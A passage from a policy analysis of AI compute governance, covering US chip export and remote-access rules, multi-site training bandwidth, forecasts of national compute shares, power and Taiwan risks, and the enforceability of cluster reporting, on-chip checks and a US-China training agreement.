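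The rule is interim, open for public comment until January 19, 2027, and a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. A law would last longer, and the House has passed the remote-access bill introduced by Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York. Proposals in the Senate would make the Commerce Department track AI chips and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chip-making equipment, according to ABC News.

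The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, is milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said China should not be able to avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy." Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would depend on companies' willingness to report some of their best customers.

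### Training one model at several sites

A developer that cannot get enough chips in one place can try to train one model across several sites. In the simplest method, each site keeps a complete copy of the model and works on different training data. After a short stretch of work, called a step, the sites exchange the changes each has calculated, average them and apply the result to every copy. The copies stay identical, as if one large cluster had done the work.

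The exchange requires a lot of bandwidth. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every site has to send about two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit per second. If a step takes 20 seconds and the chips wait during each exchange, they work for only 20 of every 36 seconds. The developer can reduce the wait by letting each site work alone for many steps before averaging. The table gives the share of time the chips spend working under these assumptions.

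| Speed of the link | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 terabits per second | 11% | 93% |
| 1 terabit per second | 56% | 99% |
| 10 terabits per second | 93% | over 99% |

Distance matters little when a training run is split between countries. A round trip between Singapore and Virginia takes at least 155 milliseconds, a small delay in a 20-second training step. Link capacity matters much more, so international bandwidth helps determine whether a run can cross a border. A country with a modest number of chips and excellent cables could contribute to a run based elsewhere.

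When sites exchange updates less often, their copies of the model drift apart, and the averaged model may learn less from the same amount of computing. This problem tends to grow with the number of sites. Each site also has to be large enough to hold and train a full copy, and a site that is slow or loses power can delay the others. If a run spans two countries, either government could interrupt it.

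Developers have used both approaches. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, in several of its own data centers, connected by its private network. In 2024 the American startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on chips spread over three continents, with infrequent exchanges of data over the ordinary internet. The model had 10 billion weights and used at most 112 H100s at a time, whereas Colossus had 200,000 chips in one place a few months later. Training across borders therefore works on a small scale. Leading developers seldom publish how they divide a run among sites, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the biggest cross-border runs have become.

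The November rule already covers some of this, because its threshold of about 760 H100s also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers, which share resources and balance work among themselves. If one cloud company offered a Chinese developer 500 H100s at each of ten connected sites, the total would be 5,000 and the company would need a license. The outcome is less clear if the developer rented 500 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and connected them itself, because the rule depends on what the supplier knows, and each supplier might not know about the other nine. Morrison Foerster lists the method of adding up linked sites among the main points on which companies should consider commenting.

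## Growth arithmetic and forecasts

Owners seldom move working chips abroad, so national shares of AI compute change mainly when new chips go to different countries from the old ones. How fast they change therefore depends on how much new equipment arrives each year compared with how much is already installed.

### How much of the stock is new

Suppose the world has 100 chips at the start of a year and 250 at the end, and nobody retires any. Then 150 of the 250, or 60%, are less than a year old. In general, if a stock grows by a factor *g* in a year, the new part is:

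share under a year old = 1 − 1/*g*

The growth rate of AI compute has fallen since the first estimates. Epoch AI calculated that the stock has grown by an average factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, but that average includes 2023, when the compute added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024 the quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, and the total stock grew by a factor of 2.6 over the latest year. These figures are consistent, because a stock eventually grows at the same rate as its additions if that rate holds steady. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

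International bandwidth grows far more slowly. TeleGeography reports that it rose 23% in 2026, to 2,259 terabits per second, the same rate as its average since 2022. AI has had little effect on it so far. Traffic from AI services on home and office networks grew 90% in 2025, but it is still negligible next to video streaming and social media.

| Stock | Growth factor per year | Share under a year old |
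|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, average since 2022 | 3.3 | 70% |
| World AI compute, latest year | 2.6 | 62% |
| World AI compute in 2031, as Europe 2031 projects | 1.25 | 20% |
| International bandwidth, 2026 | 1.23 | 19% |

Installed bandwidth, which Hilbert measured, probably grew faster than international bandwidth. The gap in bandwidth per person between rich countries and the rest widened about a thousandfold from 2000 to 2017, or by a factor of about 1.5 each year. If total installed bandwidth grew at a similar rate, about a third of it was less than a year old at any time, roughly half the share of AI compute that is that new today.

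A country's share next year is the average of its share of the existing stock and its share of the new equipment, weighted by the size of each. The table shows what the United States' share would be after one year, starting from 72%.

| US share of new equipment | Share after a year at 2.6-fold growth | Share after a year at 1.23-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 78%, as in the first half of 2026 | 76% | 73% |
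| 50% | 58% | 68% |
| None | 28% | 59% |

The American share of compute could fall by fourteen percentage points in a single year if half of the new chips went elsewhere. If compute grew as slowly as international bandwidth, the same change would reduce that share by only four points. Fast growth makes a large shift possible without making it likely. So far it has helped the United States, whose share of new chips has been larger than its share of existing compute.

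New chips take over more slowly than these figures might suggest, because manufacturers keep selling each generation for several years. Epoch AI finds that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to take about four years from its introduction to fall below half of Nvidia's total computing power. A country that can buy only the previous generation can therefore keep up for a while, although it pays for more chips and electricity.

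The difference between compute and bandwidth may also be temporary. If Europe 2031 is right that growth will slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031, national shares of compute will change almost as slowly as shares of international bandwidth. Retiring old chips would let shares change somewhat faster. If owners scrapped a tenth of their old chips in a year of 1.25 times growth, 28% of the stock would be new instead of 20%. Even so, a country that wants a much larger share has a better chance in the next few years than it will have in the 2030s.

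### Time to parity

A similar calculation gives the time a rival needs to draw level. If the leader's stock grows by a factor *a* each year and the rival's by a larger factor *b*, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of *b*/*a* each year. They are equal when enough of these yearly steps have canceled the leader's original advantage:

years to parity = ln(leader's share ÷ rival's share) ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*)

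For example, a leader with 40% has four times as much as a rival with 10%. If the rival doubles its stock relative to the leader's every year, it catches up in two years, because ln 4 ÷ ln 2 = 2.

In Hilbert's figures, China had 1.03 times as much installed bandwidth as the United States in 2011 and about 2.2 times as much by 2014. China's bandwidth relative to that of the United States therefore grew by a factor of about 1.29 a year. If compute followed the same growth ratio, starting from shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, China would draw level in about 7.7 years, or in 2034. The next table gives the result for other ratios, including two from different periods in the bandwidth record.

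| China's yearly growth relative to the US | Where the ratio comes from | Years to parity in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Illustration | about 40 |
| 1.11 | Installed bandwidth, 2014 to 2017 | about 19 |
| 1.21 | Installed bandwidth, 2007 to 2017 | about 10 |
| 1.29 | Installed bandwidth, 2011 to 2014 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | Illustration | 4.9 |
| 2 | Illustration | 2.8 |

The answer can more than double depending on the period chosen. The ratio for 2014 to 2017 is less reliable than the others because it combines Hilbert's 2016 study with his later database.

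These results show how long catching up would take if China repeated in compute what it did in bandwidth. They are not forecasts, and there are good reasons to doubt that China will do so. China had already caught up in bandwidth by 2011, so the 1.29 measures how fast it pulled away from a country of similar size in the ranking. But it has only about a seventh of America's compute, and export controls limit what it can buy.

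The recent trend is in the opposite direction. American compute grew faster than the combined compute of all other countries in the first half of 2026, because the United States received 78% of new compute, more than its share of the existing stock. There is no separate figure for China in those months, but if its growth ratio is below 1, the gap is widening and the formula yields no date for closing it.

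To achieve a ratio of 1.29, China would need about 14% of the world's new compute in the first year, if all other countries kept their combined 18% and world compute again grew 2.6-fold. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is a little over 2% of the world's new compute, so most of the rest would have to come from imports, smuggling or other Chinese designers. If world growth had already slowed to 1.25-fold, China would need about 22% of the new compute to achieve the same ratio.

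China's starting share matters less, because the formula uses its logarithm. At 1.29, China would need a little over ten years if it had 5% today and about six if it had 15%. A 15% share is possible. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100, that would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, over twice Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling up to the end of 2025. The comparison is rough, because the two totals may cover different periods and newer chips do more work per watt.

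### Forecasts of national shares

In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues concluded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States would probably stay ahead until at least 2031. Their main reasons were the country's lead in cloud computing and AI development, its control of chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and a government determined to keep the lead. The possible threats they saw were power shortages, foreign governments' spending on their own data centers, and competition from China. They considered most of the foreign projects small next to the leading American clusters.

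This forecast is cautious, because a leader can lose much of its share and still lead. To prove it wrong from its present 10% share, China would have to outgrow the United States by a factor of almost 1.6 every year until April 2031, which is considerably faster than it did in bandwidth.

Europe 2031 forecasts that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe about 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11%, which leaves a little under 70% for the United States. The effective number of countries would be about 2.0, close to today's 1.9.

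These shares are of a total of about 370 gigawatts of data center capacity, up from 30 at the start of 2026. Europe 2031 predicts that the supply of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines will limit growth to 1.25 times a year. It assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031, enough in theory to make 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onward. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could make 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast requires.

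The regional shares rest on less detailed evidence. For Europe, the forecasters built a database of existing and announced sites. For the rest of the world, they relied mostly on announcements from countries such as the UAE, India, South Korea and Canada. Those gigawatt-scale projects total almost 24 gigawatts, but the forecast share, 11% of 370 gigawatts, is about 41, so many smaller or unannounced projects would also have to succeed. The Chinese figure comes from another group's unpublished work. The American share is what remains after subtracting the other three, so any error in them would affect it. The calculation also mixes definitions, because it counts data centers located in Europe but starts from an estimate of what Chinese companies own.

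Europe 2031 measures shares in gigawatts, which makes China look stronger because its chips need more electricity for the same work. The paper's figures give China 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents. If Chinese chips were still as far behind in efficiency in 2031, China's forecast 15% share of gigawatts would be about 7% of H100-equivalents, and the American share would be about three quarters. So although the forecast shows China gaining on the United States, China's share of H100-equivalents in 2031 could still be below the 10% in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate.

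Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which a much more ambitious policy triples Europe's share to 15%. Most of the gain would come from the United States, which would lose about nine points but still have around 60%. China would lose about one and a half points. The extra sites would open late, when compute would be growing more slowly and each new data center would change the shares less.

### How earlier forecasts have done

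The forecast from Pilz and colleagues has held for its first twenty months. They cited the AI Diffusion Rule among the measures that protected the American position, but the American share rose even though the Trump administration announced the next month that it would not enforce the rule. This suggests that demand from American companies did more to maintain that share than the worldwide licensing rule could have.

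The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario AI 2027, made a more exact prediction. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to change little through 2027. The table compares these shares with Epoch AI's customs-based figures.

| | AI Futures Project, for 2024 to 2027 | Epoch AI, compute added since 2022 |
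|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 72% |
| China | 15% | 10% |
| All other countries | 10% | 18% |

The prediction for the United States was close, but the one for China was 1.5 times the measured share, and other countries have almost twice their predicted share. Part of the difference may come from measurement. Epoch AI had earlier put the American share of frontier capacity at about 75% for the end of 2025, while customs data imply 68% for all capacity added before 2026. Because these estimates for nearly the same date differ by seven points, a forecast error of three points is about as small as anyone can verify.

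The forecast was also easy, since "no change" is often right over two or three years. But it would have been wrong for national shares of bandwidth between 2011 and 2014, when China's share went from slightly larger than that of the United States to more than twice as large.

Growth forecasts have been both too low and too high. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated from the performance of leading AI supercomputers, which had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single data center's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The AI Futures Project projected 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. *Europe 2031* has since lowered this to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, in line with the AI Futures Project's own newer work.

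### The case that China's power supply will let it overtake

The best argument for a change of leader is based on electricity supply. The blog Awesome Capital (2025) reproduces estimates that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over 15 times as much as the United States. Europe 2031 forecasts that all the AI data centers in the world will need less power than that in 2031. Data centers account for 2.3% of China's energy use, compared with 8.9% in the United States, so China could expand them a great deal before they competed seriously with homes and factories.

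Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time. If the capacity added in 2024 averages a quarter of its maximum output, it supplies about 107 gigawatts, still more than three times what the world's AI data centers could use at the start of 2026.

Cheap, plentiful power would also help China make up for worse chips. Europe 2031's figures imply that Chinese hardware needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. A Chinese company with power to spare can supply that extra electricity, which an American company waiting years for a grid connection cannot do. If China learned to make enough chips, even mediocre ones, it could keep adding them while American companies waited for electricity. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls energy "China's Expanding Edge," though it calls hardware the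 clearest American advantage.

The argument depends on whether chips or electricity will be scarcer. Chips are scarcer in China today. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make up to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Even at 2.5 kilowatts each, these would use 45 gigawatts, less than half the average output of the generating capacity China added in 2024. Electricity is therefore unlikely to limit Chinese compute this decade, and a larger surplus would not produce more chips.

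The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips on its own in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict. It is confident in an American lead because it expects AI to reach a decisive stage in 2027 or 2028, before China's energy advantage matters. It agrees that China will be in a strong position if progress takes longer.

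Rhodium Group argues more broadly that the American debate focuses on semiconductors, leading models and cloud services, where the United States is strong, and too little on raw materials, 6G networks and consumer devices. China could win many customers for AI products in those areas even with a small share of the world's compute. The argument is therefore more relevant to who profits from AI than to where the chips will be.

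### Power shortages and opposition in the United States

Electricity could weaken the American position even if China never gets enough chips. Under Europe 2031's projection, the United States would have about 255 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031. If it started 2026 with 72% of the world's 30 gigawatts, or about 22, it would have to add almost 40 gigawatts a year for six years. According to Awesome Capital's figures, the country added less than 29 gigawatts of generating capacity for all purposes in 2024.

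If American AI data centers could add only 29 gigawatts a year, and the chips they couldn't power went abroad, the United States would reach about 195 gigawatts in 2031, a little over half of the world total. It would still be well ahead of any other country, but the effective number of countries would probably rise to between three and four. This test is rough because the 29 gigawatts is net of plant closures, and companies can build their own generators. But it suggests that power is the weakest point in any forecast that keeps the American share near 70%.

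Local opposition makes the problem harder to solve with money. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading AI cluster would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if its growth continued, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expect a site that size to have severe trouble with permits and equipment, and possibly with the local community. If a company split its training among several sites, it would need the consent of more communities, but each would face a smaller project and one refusal would do less damage.

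### A halt in financing

The money for new chips could also run out. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to use their savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace. Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks building much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

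A slump that hit every country equally would leave national shares almost unchanged. If world growth fell to 10% a year, only 9% of the stock at the end of a year would be new, so no country could gain much share in that year. The United States would have fewer new chips than it planned, but it would keep its lead. Bankruptcies would probably change the owners of existing data centers more than their locations, as they did with cables after the telecom crash.

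A slump confined to American companies is a greater threat to that lead. Of every 100 units of compute in the world today, the United States has 72 and China has 10, and about 62 of the 100 were added in the past year. If American companies stopped buying chips completely while China kept adding 10% of that amount each year, China would gain about 6 units a year and need about ten years to catch up. Such an extreme case is very unlikely, and China would have trouble keeping up the pace if its supply still depended on imports. But unsold American chips would become cheaper, and a government that wanted to restrict their sale to China would face more pressure from their makers.

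### A Taiwan crisis

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island could interrupt nearly all of the world's supply of advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict would threaten the American lead in AI, which depends on Taiwan's supply chain. China's economy would probably suffer more than America's. Epoch AI traced chips through the industries that use them and found that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Insurance Journal (2026) reported an estimate that a war would reduce GDP in the first year by 11% in China, 6.6% in the United States and 23% in South Korea.

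These estimates describe whole economies, which use chips in cars, phones and machinery. The effect on shares of AI compute could be the reverse. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that everyone would lose access to Taiwanese chip production, while factories in mainland China would be hard to shut down without bombing them. American companies would lose most of their new chips, and Chinese companies would lose imports they can already barely get.

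The United States' existing lead would protect it for some time. At the end of 2025 it had roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, calculated as 72% of Stanford HAI's world total, and China had about 1.9 million. If the United States then received no more and Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate of 880,000 a year, China would need about twelve years to close the gap. At the 12 to 18 million a year in the optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei could close the same gap in less than a year, though the American stock would be larger by then.

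A crisis in the next year or two would therefore probably leave the ranking unchanged, while one in the 2030s could change it. The calculation does not account for chips wearing out, TSMC's factories in the United States or any war damage to Chinese production. Expanding American production would not end American chipmakers' dependence on China. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) states that they buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors.

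## What compute governance needs from concentration

A country's share of AI compute matters to a regulator only if the regulator's rules depend on where the chips are. Export licenses for chips depend mainly on who makes them, whereas data center laws depend on which country the data centers are in. If much of the hosting moved to other countries, export licenses would still work, but data center laws would lose most of their effect.

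### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on four properties of AI compute. A large cluster is detectable because it needs a big building and tens of megawatts of power. Its owner can exclude people from using it, most simply by disconnecting it from the network. Officials can quantify it by counting the chips and looking up their speed. Finally, only a few companies can make the chips.

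Software is much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Trained models are also hard to withhold, since a thief who steals the weights can run them elsewhere on fairly few chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to regulate the development of the most advanced models as well as their use.

It is easier to locate a data center than to learn what it is used for. Satellite images don't show which programs are running, so a regulator needs the owner's records or its own inspectors. Inspectors would at least have a manageable number of places to visit, since the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

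Supply chain concentration concerns who makes the chips, not who hosts them. TSMC would be just as dominant if its chips went to fifty countries in equal amounts. The other three properties apply to chips anywhere, but a government can use them only where it has some authority over the site or its owner. Rules enforced at the factory can therefore work even when hosting is widely spread, while rules enforced at the data center need hosting to be highly concentrated.

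### What each tool depends on

The table assumes that the American share of hosting falls from 72% to 52% and that countries other than China gain the difference. For a shift this large to happen in one year at the latest growth rate, the United States would have to receive only about 40% of the world's new compute, compared with 78% in the first half of 2026.

| Tool | Layer it acts on | Governments that must take part | Effect of the 20-point shift |
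|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licensing | Manufacture | United States, with help from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | Small; more chips would need a license |
| Reporting of large clusters | Hosting | Every major host | American reports could cover at most 52% of compute, not 72% |
| Duties on cloud companies | Ownership | United States, for most of the market | Small if American companies own the new sites |
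| Checks built into chips | Manufacture | United States and Taiwan, with importers' consent | Small |
| National licensing of training runs | Hosting or use | United States and China | Large if the law covers sites, small if it covers developers |
| Agreement between states | Hosting | United States and China at least | Coverage falls from 82% to 62% |

Export licensing would reach more chips if data centers moved abroad, because a chip sent to Malaysia needs a license, to which the US government can attach conditions, while a chip sent to Texas doesn't. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and notice if it goes to a third country, without giving them the means to do either.

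The United States briefly required companies to report large clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run a reporting system, although nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had a reason to lie.

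If a fifth of the world's compute moved from the United States to other hosts, American officials would need those hosts to collect similar reports and share them. Electricity records could help find undeclared clusters, but power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

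Governments could require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report unusually large jobs. These rules could start from records that the companies already keep for billing, such as how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from power use and similar signals, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

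A customer could also divide a job among several cloud companies, much as money launderers divide a large deposit. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, its developers could have hidden the work by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Cloud companies would have to share information to detect this.

The US government could impose these duties on most of the market by itself, because five American hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute. An Oracle data center in Malaysia would still have to comply, although local privacy law might limit what Oracle could report. The duties would cover much less compute if Malaysian companies bought the chips instead.

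Checks built into chips would work wherever the chips went. One design that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 security circuits across each chip. Every circuit would count down an allowance of computation, and the chip would stop working unless its owner obtained a new license. Each circuit would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up to about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

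No working prototype of such a licensing system exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years before enough chips have the checks. If work started in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034, by which time China may be making large numbers of advanced chips without foreign help. The checks would also spread faster if compute grew faster. If every new chip had one, they would cover 85% of the world's compute after two years of 2.6-fold annual growth, but only 36% after two years of 1.25-fold annual growth.

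Countries that import chips may also refuse to buy hardware that the United States can switch off. One proposal would require most of a group of governments to approve certain training runs before they start, but nobody has put it into practice. Ansari argues that even checks that could be defeated would be enough if cheating cost companies more than complying, and if a government that tampered with its chips left evidence for inspectors to find.

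A national licensing law would require permission for training runs above a certain size. If it applied to data centers in the United States, an American developer could avoid it by renting chips in Canada. Applying it to developers headquartered in the United States would prevent this. That version depends on developers being concentrated in a few countries, and they are even more concentrated than hosts, since American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the compute used to train notable models.

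The license office would also need a sensible threshold. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 notable models will have used over 10²⁶ operations by 2030, so a threshold that covers only a few leading models today would cover many ordinary ones within several years.

### An agreement between the United States and China

Since the United States and China host about 82% of AI compute, inspectors from the two countries could in principle cover most of the world's AI chips without entering a third country. How much protection this gives depends on what developers could train with the other 18%.

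Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If 18% of them were outside the United States and China, that was about 2.9 million. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a way to convert chips into training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that speed. In three months, or 7.9 million seconds, 200,000 H100s would perform:

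200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × (7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations

The same discussion puts Anthropic's Mythos training run at about 10²⁷ operations. The largest known run in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

Some proposed limits are far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its developer. The table applies the calculation above to each size.

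| Training run | Operations | H100-equivalents needed for three months | Share of the 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.006% |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 0.06% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 80,000 | 3% |
| Mythos, estimate | 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 5.5% |

Other countries therefore have enough chips in total for about 18 simultaneous runs the size of Mythos, though they could not do this in practice because the chips are spread over many countries and owners, and most are busy with other work. But one large site would be enough for one run. If the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi held as many H100s per megawatt as Colossus, they would have room for about 130,000, which could exceed Grok 4's training compute within three months.

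The newest models have probably used more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, while the world's total compute has been growing 2.6-fold. If both trends continued, the chips outside the United States and China could support only about half as many leading runs each year as the year before. But a run of fixed size would use a shrinking share of those chips.

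A third country would need experienced developers as well as chips, so chips are probably not the main obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that the laws of countries such as India and Singapore could become important if developers train highly capable models there.

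The United States also has some authority over chips in third countries. American companies own 48% of data center projects abroad, by investment value. If they own the same share of the chips in third countries, American and Chinese law together would cover about 91% of the world's AI compute. The other 9% would still be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The two governments would then need the remaining hosts to join, or would have to limit their supply of new chips.

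The draft treaty would need nearly every country to take part because its limits are so low. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the 160 needed to reach 10²⁴ operations in three months would cost about $5 million, which many universities could afford. The treaty would therefore ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. With 16, a developer would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only nine days to reach 10²².

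A shift in hosting could also weaken the agreement without changing how much compute it covers. If 20 percentage points moved from the United States to China, the two countries would still host 82%, but the American share would fall from about seven times China's to less than twice China's.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) explains why this matters with a model of two countries that agree to pause. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The leader needs enough warning to restart its own program before the follower arrives, so each country pays to monitor the other.

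Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program could catch up faster each month. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond, and in Gan's main example the cost exceeds the benefit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement would therefore be easier to sustain with today's unequal shares than with equal ones, even though the two countries' combined total would be the same.

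Gan's numbers are illustrations based on assumed costs and benefits. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months (fourfold a year), faster than the latest 2.6-fold growth. At the slower rate, the agreement might last longer.

### Better algorithms

The most common objection to compute governance is that developers keep finding ways to build models with the same capabilities using less compute. A compute threshold that covers every dangerous model today could miss an equally dangerous one in a few years.

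Estimates of the speed vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability and found that the training compute they needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, with individual estimates from twofold to 400-fold. It calls this method quite unreliable because there are few suitable models to compare.

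These rates determine how long a compute limit can keep a given ability out of reach. Suppose a model needs 160,000 H100s for three months today. Smaller developers could match it with 1,600 H100s after about 6.6 years at a twofold improvement each year, 2.6 years at sixfold, or two years at tenfold.

Supporters of compute governance can reply that the leading developers use the better algorithms too. These developers have kept increasing their training compute, so the most capable models still come from very large clusters. A government that watches those clusters will usually see a new ability there first and have some years to prepare before the ability becomes cheap.

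The gains may also be smaller for people with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the gain for a run of 10¹⁶ operations could be only 20-fold. This is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists, but much less so about a company with 2,000 chips, which can train at a scale hundreds of millions of times larger.

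One such company has already come close to the leaders. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it used 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, equivalent to running about 2,000 chips for 58 days. Export controls also affected V3, since DeepSeek trained it on the weaker H800 chip.

Developers can also take advantage of how a rule counts compute. Ansari describes a method in which a developer trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model that stays below. A newer model can also need less training compute than its predecessor even when the developer isn't trying to evade a rule. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop partly to OpenAI putting more effort into the later stages of training. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose from about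 $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it would have been harder to stay below a threshold based on a developer's total compute than one based on a single training run.

Compute limits can therefore delay the spread of an ability but not stop it permanently. Lower thresholds would extend the delay but also bring many more companies and countries under the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would also restrict some research on algorithms, but compliance with those restrictions would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

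### Running models instead of training them

Most proposals focus on training, but companies use a large part of their compute for inference, which means running finished models. Sastry and colleagues cite industry estimates from around 2021 that inference accounted for 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning and about 90% of Amazon's machine learning work. Frontier developers use a smaller share of their compute for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between inference and research, including training, after giving research the larger share in 2024.

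Demand for inference has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Extra compute during inference can also make a model more capable, for instance by letting it reason for longer or try several answers and choose the best. A threshold for training compute doesn't account for the growth in inference or the capability it can add.

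A popular service needs large data centers, even though Sastry and colleagues suggest that one copy of a leading model might need only a few dozen chips. A government with authority over the main cloud companies could stop someone from running a million agents at once, but it could not find every small group running a single copy.

Control of inference therefore depends heavily on access to the weights. If a developer keeps them private, its home government can regulate the company. If the developer publishes them, users in any country can run the model on their own chips or adapt it, typically with less than 1% of the original training compute. A high concentration of chips then limits how many copies people can run, but doesn't determine which countries have the model.

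Inference could also reduce concentration in hosting, because network delay and data-location laws give companies a reason to serve some users from nearby. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had worked out a complete approach to governing inference compute. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) classifies possible measures by how feasible they are.

### Building around a chokepoint

A government that uses a chokepoint gives others a reason to avoid it, as Britain found with its telegraph cables. Ansari cites a game-theory study by Yoon and colleagues that found a similar problem with export controls. Very strict controls can speed up a rival's own chip development, and very loose ones are easy to evade.

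The evidence from China is mixed. Huawei still makes far less AI compute than Nvidia, but Chinese developers have built competitive models. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, Adarsh R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that placed the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. Better algorithms, smuggled chips and rented chips may all have helped Chinese developers, so their progress does not show that the controls had no effect on Chinese models.

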